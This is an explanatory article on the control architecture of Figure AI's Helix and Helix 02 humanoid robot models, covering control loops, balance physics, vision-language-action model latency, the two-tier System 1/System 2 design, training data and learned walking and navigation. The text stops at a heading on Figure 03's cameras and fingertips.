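# The three control tiers of Figure AI's Helix 02 humanoid robot model

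## Why humanoid robots have used separate controllers for walking and handling objects

Helix 02 is a neural-network model that controls a humanoid robot's whole body, including its legs and fingers. Its maker, Figure AI, is a company in San Jose, California, that Brett Adcock founded in 2022, according to Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026). The model was first demonstrated on 27 January 2026, according to Ngo's *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (2026). Figure's announcement, *Introducing Helix 02*, describes three tiers: one interprets scenes and language, one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and one adjusts the robot's balance 1,000 times a second.

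Figure presents this design as an alternative to the usual one, in which one program controls walking and another controls the handling of objects. Engineers have usually separated the two partly because of mechanics and partly because of how quickly a robot has to react.

### Control loops and delay

A robot moves by repeating a control loop, in which it reads its sensors, computes the next command and sends that command to its motors. The control rate is the number of new commands per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A 50 Hz controller sends a command every 20 milliseconds (ms), a 200 Hz controller every 5 ms and a 1,000 Hz (1 kHz) controller every 1 ms.

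A controller's delay, the time between a sensor reading and the command that depends on it, is separate from its command rate. A controller can send 50 commands a second and still act on a picture half a second old if it computed a batch of commands from that picture.

Proprioceptive readings, which measure a robot's own joint positions, speeds and body motion, are much quicker to process than camera images. In *HumanoidNDM* (2026), a study of robots that copy recorded movements, the controller receives joint positions and speeds, the direction of gravity and the body's rate of rotation. For a robot with 29 joints, those readings come to 64 numbers, compared with about 150,000 in a single color image of 224 by 224 pixels.

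### From joint target to motor torque

Many learned controllers for humanoids output joint targets, the positions that the joints should reach next, and leave the motor forces to a simple formula. *HumanX* (2026), on learning skills from videos of people, gives the standard version:

torque = Kp × (target − position) − Kd × velocity

Torque is the twisting force at the joint. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and Kp sets the spring's stiffness. The second term damps motion like a shock absorber, and Kd sets how strongly the motor resists motion. A more general form compares the joint's speed with a target speed. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) sets that target speed to zero, so the second term only damps motion.

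*DexWeave* (2026) gives values for a robot's fingers: a Kp of 20 newton-meters per radian, a Kd of 1 newton-meter-second per radian and a torque limit of 2 newton-meters. Suppose a finger joint is at 0.25 radians and moving at 0.4 radians per second toward a target of 0.30. The spring term is 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 newton-meters and the damping term is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the motor applies the difference, 0.6. If the joint reaches 0.30 still moving at that speed, the spring term is zero and the motor brakes with 0.4 newton-meters. For a joint at rest with an error of 0.2 radians, the spring term is 4 newton-meters, but the limit reduces the applied torque to 2.

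A joint under load settles slightly off its target. If an object exerts a steady torque of 0.5 newton-meters on a finger joint, the joint stops 0.025 radians short, where the spring term equals the load. To correct this, either the network must learn to set targets past the intended position, or another part of the software must supply the missing torque. DexWeave's controller supplies that torque for the waist and arms, allowing for the load at the hands.

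The torque formula can run faster than the network that sets its targets. In *SENTINEL* (2025), a network on the Unitree G1 humanoid sets targets at 50 Hz while the formula runs at 200 Hz, so each target lasts for four torque updates. The formula only keeps each joint near its own target. If the robot starts to tip over with all its joints exactly on target and at rest, the formula gives zero torque. A controller that senses the whole body has to detect the tipping and change the targets.

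### Why balance cannot wait

A standing humanoid behaves much like an upside-down pendulum. The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that humanoids have a higher center of mass and a smaller area of support than four-legged robots. When the center of mass drifts a distance x from the point above its support, gravity pushes it farther with an acceleration of ω²x, where ω depends mainly on its height. If it starts from rest, the offset grows as cosh(ωt).

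*Line Walking and Balancing for Legged Robots with Point Feet* (2020) uses the term "time constant of toppling" for how fast a robot falls if no joint moves. For a standing person, *An inverted pendulum with a springy control* takes ω, the inverse of this time constant, to be about 3 per second, so the time constant is about a third of a second. At that rate, a 1 cm offset from balance barely changes in 20 ms, but grows to 1.5 cm after a third of a second and 10 cm after a second. In the same paper's model, one type of controller can maintain balance only if its feedback delay is below about 300 ms.

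A real robot must stay well within that limit because its sensors are noisy and its motors are weak. *iCub3 Avatar System* (2022) reports raising the walking controller's rate to 500 Hz to make walking more robust. But the H1-2 robot walks with a network that runs at 50 Hz, so the physics of toppling does not by itself require a 1 kHz controller.

Choosing the next object is far less urgent. A cup on a shelf will usually still be there a second later, so deciding a second late just delays the task by a second.

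### Why large networks are slow on a robot

The networks best suited to choosing the next object are large. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text, and can describe a scene or follow an instruction. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and language and outputs robot actions. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) explains that most VLAs build on a pretrained VLM. *EagleVLA* (2026) reports that one call to π0.5, a widely used open VLA, takes about 1.4 seconds on a Jetson Orin, a small computer that fits inside a robot. In that time, the pendulum's 1 cm offset would grow to 33 cm, and the robot would be falling.

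Newer hardware narrows the gap but does not close it. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs on the more powerful Jetson AGX Thor. With optional optimizations off, a call took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds. Model size explained little of this variation. Two models with 3.1 and 3.8 billion parameters differed 53-fold in speed because the slower one generates its actions as 208 tokens, one at a time, while the faster one refines a whole batch of actions in a few steps.

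Within a single design, larger models run more slowly. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated that the Thor chip could run a model of 2.7 billion parameters at most 19 times a second, one of 9.1 billion 3.9 times and one of 16.7 billion 2.1 times. Memory bandwidth limits the speed because the chip has to fetch the network's weights for every pass. The Thor moves about 270 gigabytes a second, compared with 8,000 for a data-center chip.

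Engineers can reduce or work around this delay in several ways, each with a drawback. Running the model on a nearby server can cut the delay to as little as a third, even over Wi-Fi, and uses less of the robot's battery, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), but the robot then depends on its network connection. A VLA can also output a batch of actions per call (5 to 50 in the models that Xu and colleagues tested). This lets the robot keep moving during the next call, but it acts on old information.

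A third option is to run the large network less often than a smaller one. When Jiang and colleagues modeled this on the Thor, limiting the VLM part of the 2.7-billion-parameter model to 5 Hz raised the rate of the action part from 19 Hz to only about 28 Hz. The fast network has to use much less computation to reach hundreds of hertz on such a computer.

### How a load shifts balance and a step changes reach

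The conventional split between walking and handling is older than these networks, and its main cause is mechanical. If a 60 kg robot holds a 5 kg pot 50 cm in front of its center of mass, the combined center of mass moves forward by 3.8 cm (5 × 0.5 / 65 meters).

The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, gives a sense of how much that is. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how the team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) monitored its robot's capture point, which lies directly under the center of mass when a robot is standing still. An alarm sounded when the point was off by about 2 cm, and at 4 cm the software stopped the arms. The pot would use up nearly all of that allowance unless the legs and torso leaned back to compensate. Contact can disturb balance more than weight does. When an arm of the iCub3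 robot, under rigid position control, struck a pillar, the reaction force toppled the robot.

Walking disturbs the arms in turn. Joint targets for an arm set the hand's position relative to the shoulder, which moves with the body. A 40 cm step therefore carries the hand 40 cm, and a 5-degree turn of the torso swings a hand at 60 cm reach about 5 cm sideways. To hold a door handle during a step, the arm has to keep bending or extending, which shifts the robot's balance again.

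### Walk, stop, reach

Holding half of the body still removes this circular dependence. According to Gu and colleagues, early humanoids kept the upper body upright in most walking studies and the legs still in most table-top work, and the leg controller treated any force on the arms as a disturbance.

A state machine then joins the walking and handling controllers. It is a program that keeps one state active at a time and leaves it when a set condition is met. In *mc-mujoco* (2022), a simulated HRP-5P humanoid uses one to walk along preset footsteps to a table, stand, close its grippers on a box and lift it. Each state has its own completion criteria. Figure describes the traditional method as the same kind of sequence: walk, stop, stabilize, reach, grasp, walk again. It calls the handoffs between these steps slow, brittle and unnatural.

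Figure has a product to promote, but other robotics research supports its complaint about speed. In *Development of a Whole-body Work Imitation Learning System* (2023), a humanoid opens a pedal bin with its foot. When one foot rises more than 6 cm above the other, the system stops the movement and switches from a walking mode to a one-legged standing mode, and it reverses the procedure afterward. *ELEVATE* (2026) lists the conditions for switching modes in a four-legged robot that has an arm and props itself against a wall to reach higher. Before the robot can switch from walking to wall support, its base must be stationary and its arm in the home position for one second. A full cycle of four switches includes 2.3 seconds of these holds, plus the time needed to meet the conditions.

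Evidence also supports the claim of brittleness. Atkeson and colleagues, who ran the joint team of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University in the 2015 contest, found that their controller's commands jumped whenever a foot or hand made or broke contact, which could make the robot oscillate. Their advice, "Blend, don't switch", was to keep every possible contact in the calculation and fade each one in or out. They also noticed that no team's robot had used a stair railing or door frame for support, which they blamed on a habit of avoiding contacts because contacts complicate control.

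### The case for separate controllers

The same team's results also support using separate controllers. Its manipulation controller assumed that both feet were on the ground, so it could compute a safe region for the robot's balance and freeze the arms whenever the robot left that region. During the contest, a forearm failed, wedged a drill into a wall and pushed the robot backward. The freeze prevented a fall, and an operator recovered the robot. The team was the only one in the finals to attempt every task without a fall or physical help from a person. It gave up speed to do this, with the robot taking a nominal four seconds per step.

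In the IHMC dissertation *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, Calvert (2026) argues more broadly for behavior that people write out in explicit steps. Loco-manipulation means walking and handling objects as one continuous behavior. With explicit steps, an operator can preview the next motion, see which step is running, trace a failure afterward in the logs, and reuse a working step in a new task. IHMC's Alex robot approached and opened a push door in all 11 trials and a pull door in all 12. An expert wrote a new door behavior from scratch in under two hours of active work.

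Calvert's system also weakens part of Figure's account, because it shows that explicit steps do not force a robot to stand still between them. Its steps run on a whole-body controller that coordinates the legs, torso and arms while keeping balance, and can move the arms during walking. An earlier robot, Nadia, went through a door in 14 seconds this way. Calvert judges the system competitive with learned ones, but compared it only with their published results.

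### Training in simulation

Separate controllers are also easier to train. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error against a numerical reward, such as points for matching a commanded walking speed. It needs more trials than a physical robot could withstand. For the H1-2 network, researchers first trained an expert controller on 4,096 simulated robots at once, for about 300 million steps at 50 Hz, or roughly 70 days of robot time.

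Using such a controller on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer. When Boston Dynamics (2025) announced a research partnership on its Atlas humanoid, it described this transfer as one of the hardest parts of applying reinforcement learning to robots, because simulated physics never exactly matches real physics. Engineers often address this with domain randomization, in which they vary physical properties such as friction and mass in the simulator during training so that the controller learns to tolerate differences.

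The more joints a controller commands, the more possible movements trial and error has to search. *PILOT* (2026) cites a system, HOMIE, that applies reinforcement learning only to the legs and moves the arms with the torque formula. This simplifies training, but the upper body is stiff and has limited reach. In split designs generally, the two controllers may also have conflicting objectives. According to *OmniClone* (2026), recent research increasingly favors a single controller for the whole body, but the split remains in use. *FORGE* (November 2026) lists it as one of two main approaches and says it makes walking steadier but coordination weaker. FORGE's own method falls between the two, keeping a finished walking controller fixed and training a second network to add corrections to it.

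## February 2025: the first Helix controls the upper body with two tiers

Figure first worked around the slowness of large networks by running two networks at different speeds. The original Helix, announced in February 2025, is a VLA for a humanoid's upper body. System 2 (S2), a VLM with 7 billion parameters, interprets images and instructions 7 to 9 times a second. System 1 (S1), a network with 80 million parameters, issues movement commands at 200 Hz. These numbers come from *Helix*, Figure's technical post on the model. At those rates, S1 sends 22 to 29 commands for every update from S2.

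The names come from a theory in psychology that contrasts fast, intuitive judgment (System 1) with slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Robotics researchers had used the idea before Helix. According to *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a model called LCB pioneered the two-part structure. Four months before Helix, *HiRT* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) paired a 7-billion-parameter VLM with a small, fast network on a single robot arm. When the target object moved at 1 cm per second, the pair succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 48% for a VLM that output actions directly.

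Figure calls Helix "first-of-its-kind", which is true of what it controlled but not of its two-part structure, which HiRT already had. HiRT issued 9.8 commands a second to one arm and its gripper, while Helix issued 200 a second across 35 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), including those of individual fingers.

### How System 2 turns a command into a latent vector

S2 receives an image from the robot's camera, the current wrist pose and finger positions, and a command in ordinary language, such as "Pick up the desert item". A VLM works on tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text or part of an image, so Figure converts the images and the robot's state into the same form.

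S2 then outputs a single latent vector, a list of numbers with no fixed human-readable meaning. S1 receives the same images and state as S2 but not the text, so the instruction can reach S1 only through this vector. For example, if a toy cactus and a cup are on the table, the vector is the only input to S1 that changes with which one the user asks for.

Passing on a vector rather than words also saves time. Zou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a similar system for a robot made by their company, Astribot, and describe it in *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation*. The system's 3-billion-parameter VLM generates 36 action tokens one after another, and reached only 3.27 Hz on a powerful desktop graphics card. Helix's S2 is more than twice as large and ran at least twice as often on the robot's own low-power hardware. That speed is plausible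 if S2 computes its vector in one pass without generating tokens, which is how Zou and colleagues interpret Figure's public materials.

It is less clear what information the vector carries. Cui and colleagues studied this in an open model in which a 7-billion-parameter VLM passes one vector to a smaller network. They compared the vector with the model's representations of words while a simulated block moved across a table. The vector mostly matched words from the instruction and barely changed as the block moved. Running the VLM once every 60 steps instead of every step made little difference to success.

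The robot still did better with the VLM's images, completing an average of 3.45 tasks in a row out of five, compared with 1.77 without them. When the researchers also trained the vector to predict the robot's next action, the average rose to 4.01. Figure has published no comparable test of Helix, so it is unclear whether S2's vector closely follows changes in the scene or does little more than restate the command. Figure also hasn't published the name of Helix's VLM or the length of the vector.

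### How System 1 turns the vector into movement

S1 is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. It combines the vector with its own view of the scene in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, which detects patterns at several scales, turns the current camera image into visual features. Figure pretrained this part entirely in simulation.
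2. A learned layer converts S2's vector into the format of S1's tokens.
3. S1 adds the converted vector to the sequence of visual features. If the image yields 200 tokens and the vector becomes one more, the transformer processes 201.
4. The encoder half of the transformer processes this sequence, and the decoder half draws on the result to compute the next movements. This drawing of one sequence on another is called cross-attention.

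The network turned camera pixels into target poses for the wrists, the bend and sideways spread of the fingers, and target orientations for the torso and head. A wrist pose specifies a position and orientation in space, not joint angles, so other software had to work out how the shoulder and elbow should move, and then the motor torques. Figure's post does not describe that software.

S1 also outputs a "percentage task completion" value, which estimates how much of the current task is done. This lets Helix predict when a behavior should end, making it easier to run several in sequence. For example, the next command can begin once the value for "open the drawer" approaches 100%.

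At 200 Hz, the motors received a new target every 5 ms, but S1 did not necessarily take a new image into account that often. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, published a week after the launch, explains that S1 outputs "chunks", each a series of actions spaced at 200 Hz. A later post, *Scaling Helix*, adds that S1 originally observed the robot's state, output a short movement of fixed length and only then observed again. Figure did not publish the length of a chunk.

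### Training on 500 hours of demonstrations

Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation, in which several operators controlled several robots remotely. Figure says the dataset is less than 5% of the size of earlier VLA datasets.

Figure used a VLM to generate instructions for the recordings afterward. The VLM processed short clips from the robots' cameras and produced an instruction that would have led to the action in each. Operators therefore didn't have to work through a script of commands, but some of Helix's understanding of language depends on how well the VLM described the clips.

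For each moment in a clip, S2 computes a vector z from the image, state and instruction. S1 uses z and its own inputs to predict an action a, and training compares a with the human operator's action a*. Figure used a "standard regression loss", a measure of the numerical distance between the two, without giving the formula. A common choice, and the one that Zhang and colleagues used for arm position, is the squared error:

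L = ‖a − a*‖²

If the operator moved the wrist 32 cm forward and S1 predicts 30 cm, the squared error is 4 square centimeters. Training then computes gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The gradient for S2's weights, θ₂, passes through S1:

∂L/∂θ₂ = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂z × ∂z/∂θ₂

From right to left, the factors are the effect of S2's weights on the vector z, the effect of z on the action, and the effect of the action on the error. S2 learns to produce whatever vector helps S1 match the operator, so nobody has to specify what the numbers in z should mean. Adjusting all parts of a system together from its final error is called end-to-end training.

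When Cui and colleagues connected a VLM to an already trained action network without first training the connecting layer, the robot completed no tasks. They found that training this layer first was unnecessary when the action network started from scratch. Helix's S2 started as a VLM pretrained on internet data, but Figure mentions no pretraining of the action network, S1, beyond its vision part. Training both in a single stage, as Figure did, fits that finding.

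Training a VLM on robot data can also erode the general knowledge that makes it useful. In the same study, the system completed 3.53 tasks in a row on standard instructions when the researchers adjusted the VLM, and 3.28 when they froze it and trained only one added token. On more varied wording, the frozen VLM did better, with 2.09 tasks compared with 1.74 for the adjusted one. Figure does not say how many of S2's weights it trained. As evidence that Helix kept its general knowledge, Figure reports that a robot picked up a toy cactus when asked for "the desert item", and that its robots handled thousands of objects absent from the training data. It gives no success rate for those objects.

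Regression can also fail when operators do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach around the left side of a bottle and half around the right, the movement with the smallest squared error goes between the two, and the hand hits the bottle. Zou and colleagues instead used a diffusion method, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of the possible movements. Regression works better when operators all do a task the same way, and Figure reported significant improvements in its package-handling work after it had operators refine and standardize their technique.

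### Training with System 2's delay

While the robot is working, S2's vector is always based on an older camera image than the one S1 is using. If S2 runs at 8 Hz and each pass takes the full 125 ms, the image behind the vector is 125 ms old when the vector arrives and 250 ms old just before the next vector replaces it. If training always gave both networks the same image, S1 would never learn to handle this gap.

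During training, Figure therefore gave S2 an older observation than S1. It matched the time gap to the measured difference in delay between the two networks on the robot, but did not publish the size of the gap.

In *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026) tested how much such training matters in another two-part model. They trained one version on matching images and another with the VLM's information up to 40 steps out of date. They then slowed the VLM down and ran 500 simulated arm tasks at each rate.

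| Training | No delay | VLM at 5 Hz | 2.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 0.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images | 81.8% | 63.0% | 23.5% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Up to 40 steps old | 85.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 81.8% |

At 5 Hz, the column closest to Helix's 7 to 9 Hz, the version trained on matching images still lost 19 percentage points, although its fast network had its own up-to-date camera images. Training with a narrower range of delays, up to 8 steps, protected the model at 5 Hz but not at 1 Hz, where success fell to 11.8%. A fixed offset like Figure's should therefore work best when S2's speed stays fairly steady.

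These results seem to conflict with those of Cui and colleagues, who trained without any delay and saw little harm from a slow VLM. The difference may come from what the VLM passes on. In Cui and colleagues' model, the vector barely changed with the scene, so an old vector was almost as good as a new one. Dey and colleagues pass on a much larger set of numbers from several layers of the VLM, which can hold more detail that goes out of date. Helix's need for its offset depends on how closely S2's vector follows the scene.

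### Two processes on two onboard GPUs

Helix ran entirely on the Figure 02 robot, which carries two low-power graphics processors (GPUs). Martin reports in *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing* that Figure had added the second GPU module to this robot, and that the new hardware could run AI models three times as fast as its predecessor's.

S2 runs on one GPU and S1 on the other. In the background, S2 computes a vector from the latest image, robot state and command, and writes it to shared memory. S1 reads the most recent vector without waiting for a new one. If an S2 pass takes longer than usual, S1 continues with the old vector and current images. When both networks share a chip, the large one takes computing time from the small one, which limits the gain from running them asynchronously. Separate GPUs prevent this.

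Zou and colleagues tested the same arrangement on a wheeled two-armed robot that scooped popcorn into a cup. Both parts ran on a single desktop GPU. Their slow VLM alone completed 11 of 20 trials. Adding the fast network raised this to 18 of 20, and the system produced new movements 32 times a second. π0, an open VLA whose parts run in sequence, completed 17 of 20 at 12.5 times a second. Twenty trials are too few to separate 17 successes from 18, but running the parts in parallel made the robot much faster without visibly lowering its success rate.

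The benefit is larger when something moves unexpectedly. In simulation, Dey and colleagues shifted the target object 5 cm when the robot's hand came within 10 cm of it. Their two-part model succeeded in 51.5% of trials, compared with 9.5% for a model in the style of π0. Figure claims the same advantage for Helix, citing how quickly S1 adjusts to a partner robot's movements. It has published no measurements of this advantage.

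### Two robots put away groceries

The partner robot appeared in Figure's main launch video, in which two robots put away groceries that neither had handled before. Both ran identical copies of Helix, with no roles assigned in advance. They coordinated through commands such as "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right".

The source of those commands is unclear. Oitzman (2025), in *Figure humanoid robots use Helix VLA model to demonstrate household chores*, reported that a person gave a single prompt for the whole job, and that Figure described a supervisory system that broke the job into subtasks for each robot. Figure's technical post does not mention this system. If Oitzman's account is right, some of the planning in the video happened above S2.

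### Sorting packages, February to June 2025

Figure published its first detailed measurements of Helix from a commercial job. A robot picked packages off a conveyor belt and turned each one so that its barcode faced down for a scanner. Nearly all the improvements Figure describes were to S1 and its training data. Neither logistics post describes a role for S2 in the task, so the results provide little evidence about the link between the tiers.

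Figure made its first changes within a week of the launch. It replaced S1's single-camera vision with stereo vision, which provides depth information, and throughput rose by 60%. S1 also learned to estimate the position of the robot's hands from the robot's own cameras. This let Figure train a network on one robot's data and run it on several others, despite small differences in their sensors and joints.

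Figure also sped up the robot without retraining by resampling each chunk of actions into fewer actions and running them at the same 200 Hz. A chunk of 100 actions takes 0.5 seconds, while the same movement resampled to 80 actions takes 0.4 seconds. At a 50% speed-up, the robot handled packages faster than in the human demonstrations, but beyond that its movements became too imprecise.

By June 2025, Figure had added three kinds of information to S1's input:

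- **Visual memory** combines features from recent video frames, so S1 can use a label that was visible a moment ago or avoid checking the same side of a package twice. It cut about half a second from the time per package.
- **State history** is a record of recent hand, torso and head positions. It keeps movements continuous from one chunk to the next, so S1 can replan more often and correct a bad grasp partway through.
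- **Force feedback** measures how hard the robot presses on objects and surfaces. S1 learned, for example, to stop lowering its hand on contact with the belt.

Before these additions, the robot often stalled because S1 had no information about how long the robot had been in the same position. Longer chunks would have reduced the stalling but slowed the robot's reactions. With state history and force feedback added, the stalling stopped and barcode success reached 94%. Elsewhere in the same post, Figure calls visual memory the key to this improvement, so it is unclear how much each addition contributed to accuracy.

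With all three additions in place, Figure also compared versions of S1 trained on different amounts of demonstration data. Increasing the data from 10 to 60 hours cut the average time per package from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds and raised barcode success from 88.2% to 94.4%. Figure concluded that still more data would bring further gains. Data quality also mattered, as a carefully selected dataset in the earlier round had given 40% higher throughput than a dataset 50% larger.

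Figure's headline results, 4.05 seconds per package and about 95% barcode success, come from different versions. The faster version had a decoder with 50% more parameters, and Figure gives its accuracy only as "above 92%". The slower version, at 4.31 seconds and 94.4%, handles about 835 packages an hour and turns 47 of them the wrong way. The faster one, at 4.05 seconds and 92%, handles about 889 and turns 71 the wrong way. Whether the faster version is better depends on how serious a missed barcode is.

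### Legs outside the network's control

Helix controlled 35 degrees of freedom, none of them in the legs. In January 2026, Figure wrote that the original S1 "controlled the upper body and read from joint state and images". Separate software had to keep the robot standing and compensate when S1 leaned the torso or extended a loaded arm.

S1 could only make that job easier. Figure reports that force feedback helped the package-sorting robot limit how hard it pushed on its surroundings, "to avoid losing balance". A controller that commanded the legs could instead have shifted a foot or braced against the push. Helix also could not step toward something out of reach. In the grocery video, the first robot handed over items that belonged where only the other robot could reach.

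## March to October 2025: learned walking, navigation and new sensors

In March 2025, a month after launching Helix, Figure introduced a neural network trained in simulation to control walking. In September, it trained Helix to steer a walking robot, and in October it unveiled a robot with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips. Helix still controlled only where the robot walked, while a separate network controlled how its legs moved.

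### Rewards for walking like a person

According to Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, the simulator ran thousands of copies of the Figure 02 robot at once, each with different physical properties, and a single network learned to control them all. The simulated robots crossed varied terrain and had to recover from trips, slips and shoves. Figure says it collected years of data in a few hours, which is plausible, since 5,000 simulated robots running at normal speed for four hours would produce 20,000 hours of walking, or 2.3 years.

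The reward combined several terms. Figure named them but did not publish their formulas or their relative weights.

One term rewarded the robot for moving at the commanded velocity. A common version in robotics is:

reward = exp(−(commanded speed − actual speed)² / σ²)

Here σ sets how much error the reward tolerates. With σ² at 0.25 and a command of 1 meter per second, a robot moving at 0.8 meters per second earns 0.85 points and a robot standing still earns 0.02. The network therefore gets more reward as the robot gets closer to the commanded speed.

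A robot can earn those points with an ugly gait, such as short, flat-footed steps on bent knees, so Figure also rewarded the robot for imitating reference trajectories of human walking. This reward favored landing on the heel, pushing off from the toe and swinging the arms in time with the legs.

A third term concerned power consumption. Electric motors use power to hold a knee bent as well as to move it, so a term like this discourages crouched walking and wasted motion. Figure also lists terms for withstanding pushes and changes in terrain. In many such systems, a fall ends the trial, so a robot that earns one point per step and falls at step 300 of 1,000 misses out on the other 700 points.

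These reward terms can conflict. After a sideways shove, a robot may need to take a wide step to stay upright, which lowers its imitation reward because the step is not part of normal human walking. The robot falls if imitation is weighted too heavily and starts shuffling again if it is weighted too lightly. Popular Science's *Fancy humanoid robot no longer walks like it urgently needs a toilet* judged the new stride better than the one Figure had shown a month earlier, especially in the heels and lower legs, but not perfect.

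### From simulation to ten robots

Figure moved the network to physical robots without further training, and credits two techniques for this. The first was domain randomization, in which the simulated robots had different physical properties.

The second was torque feedback on the physical robot, running about 1,000 times a second. A motor in a simple simulation delivers exactly the torque the controller commands, but a real joint loses some of it to friction. If the controller commands 40 newton-meters and the joint delivers 36, the feedback loop measures the missing 4 and raises the motor's current, so the physical motor behaves more like the simulated one.

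This motor feedback ran at 1 kHz, but Figure did not say how often the walking network itself issued commands. By contrast, System 0, the fast tier of Helix 02, is a network that issues commands at 1 kHz.

Figure's video shows ten Figure 02 robots walking with the same network and no individual adjustments. This suggests that small differences between robots did not require retuning, but Figure gave no fall rate or distance walked.

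In August, Figure's engineers invited a TIME reporter to try to push over a Figure 02 connected to a gantry, and it stayed upright even against most of the reporter's weight (TIME, 2025). The engineers said that the balance and walking network had trained for hundreds of thousands of simulated hours. Figure was already calling this network "system zero" five months before it announced Helix 02.

The walking controller relied on proprioception, so it could react to a slope or a step only after touching it. In a 2026 post about production, Figure wrote that System 0 had until then been "blind to the world in front of it", and that stairs, ramps and uneven ground had required hand-tuned mode switches and help from an operator. But The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* reports that when Figure launched the robot, the company said it could manage stairs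 on its own.

### Learning to navigate from human video

In September 2025, Figure's *Project Go-Big* reported that Helix could now produce the velocity commands that the walking controller follows, using camera images and spoken requests such as "Walk to the kitchen table".

Helix learned this without robot demonstrations, entirely from egocentric video, which people recorded from their own viewpoint while going about their homes. Brookfield, an investor in Figure and an asset manager with over 100,000 residential units, provided access to the homes. TIME reported that Figure planned to expand from thousands of hours of video to millions. The effort later grew into a dataset called Index.

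For navigation, Helix outputs an SE(2) velocity command. SE(2) is the mathematical name for movements on a flat surface, which combine a change of position with a change of heading. The command consists of forward speed, sideways speed and turning speed. The table shows how a robot could walk around a kitchen island to a fridge. Forward and sideways speeds are in meters per second, turning speed is in radians per second, and positive sideways and turning values mean left.

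| Command (forward, sideways, turn) | Duration | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 4 s | 2 m straight ahead |
| (0.4, 0, −0.5) | 3.1 s | A quarter circle to the right, with a radius of 0.8 m |
| (0, 0.2, 0) | 1 s | 20 cm to the left, without turning |
| (0, 0, 0) | Until the next command | None |

The radius of the curve is the forward speed divided by the turning speed, 0.4 / 0.5. Helix keeps updating the command from new images, so it does not have to plan the whole route in advance and can steer around a chair that blocks the way.

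This format probably explains why Figure could use human video without any robot data. A person and a robot have different legs, but both can follow the same path across a floor. If a camera on someone's head moves 60 cm forward and turns 10 degrees to the left in one second, the matching command is (0.6, 0, 0.17). Figure has not explained how it obtained commands from the videos, but estimating the camera's motion would be enough.

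Handling objects is harder to learn this way. In *WholeBodyVLA*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also trained a humanoid's model on egocentric video, but they still needed teleoperation data to convert what it had learned into robot commands. They found that a single video model learned poorly from a mixture of walking and handling videos. The camera barely moves in handling videos, so most changes in the image come from the arms. The model could mistake the changes caused by camera motion in walking videos for arm motion. The researchers therefore trained a separate video model for each kind of movement.

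Figure says a single Helix network outputs both handling and navigation commands, and it calls the result a first for humanoid robots. It does not say how it combined the two kinds of training data, and it published no success rate, number of rooms or collision count.

### What a velocity command leaves out

A three-number velocity command doesn't fully specify what the legs should do. A humanoid with six joints in each leg needs 12 joint targets, and many combinations of them produce the same walking speed. At 0.5 meters per second, a robot could take one 50 cm step each second or two 25 cm steps, and the walking controller determines which. If the robot needs its left foot 10 cm farther forward to brace against a heavy door, a velocity command can't specify that placement.

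The three numbers also cannot specify a crouch, because none of them gives the body's height. The command (0, 0, 0) only means that the robot should stay where it is.

The nearest available command for closing a drawer with the robot's hip is a slow sideways movement, such as (0, 0.1, 0). The robot would step toward the drawer, but the command does not specify which part of the body should touch it or how hard to push. A walking controller that has learned to withstand shoves may also react to the drawer's resistance as if it were a shove.

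Some controllers accept a fourth number for body height, which lets the robot crouch. Figure may have used something similar. *What I Learned Watching a Humanoid Robot Do Laundry* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a robot that squatted beside a washer-dryer during the TIME reporter's August visit. Figure has not said what kind of command produced the squat.

In *OpenHLM*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits matter. They collected 40 demonstrations per task with each of several control methods and trained a VLA on each set. One method sent the legs a velocity and a body height, while another set targets for every joint. The table gives average task progress and number of footsteps over five trials.

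| Task | Velocity and height | Joint targets |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a cola can | 66.7%, 42.3 steps | 86.7%, 12.0 steps |
| Moving a cup on a shelf, with a squat | 93.3%, 38.4 steps | 80.0%, 10.5 steps |
| Throwing away a bottle, using a foot pedal | Not possible | 85.0%, 10.3 steps |

Five trials are too few to show which method is better at the first two tasks. With velocity and height commands, the robot took over three times as many steps but finished both tasks slightly sooner. The pedal task was the only one it could not do with these commands, because it required control of one foot. Velocity and height commands are therefore adequate for much ordinary fetching and carrying, but not for using the legs as tools.

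Velocity commands can also leave a robot in the wrong place. WholeBodyVLA (Jiang et al.) attributes many stumbles and wrong turns to the walking controller, not the VLA above it. Training usually rewards these controllers for matching a speed from moment to moment, which teaches them little about stopping at an exact spot. A robot that drifts sideways at 5 cm per second for four seconds ends up 20 cm off, enough to spoil a grasp. A model like Helix can detect the error in its camera images, but the robot then has to shuffle into place. WholeBodyVLA's controller accepts only −1, 0 or 1 for each direction, plus a height, so that starting and stopping are explicit commands.

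### Figure 03's cameras and fingertips

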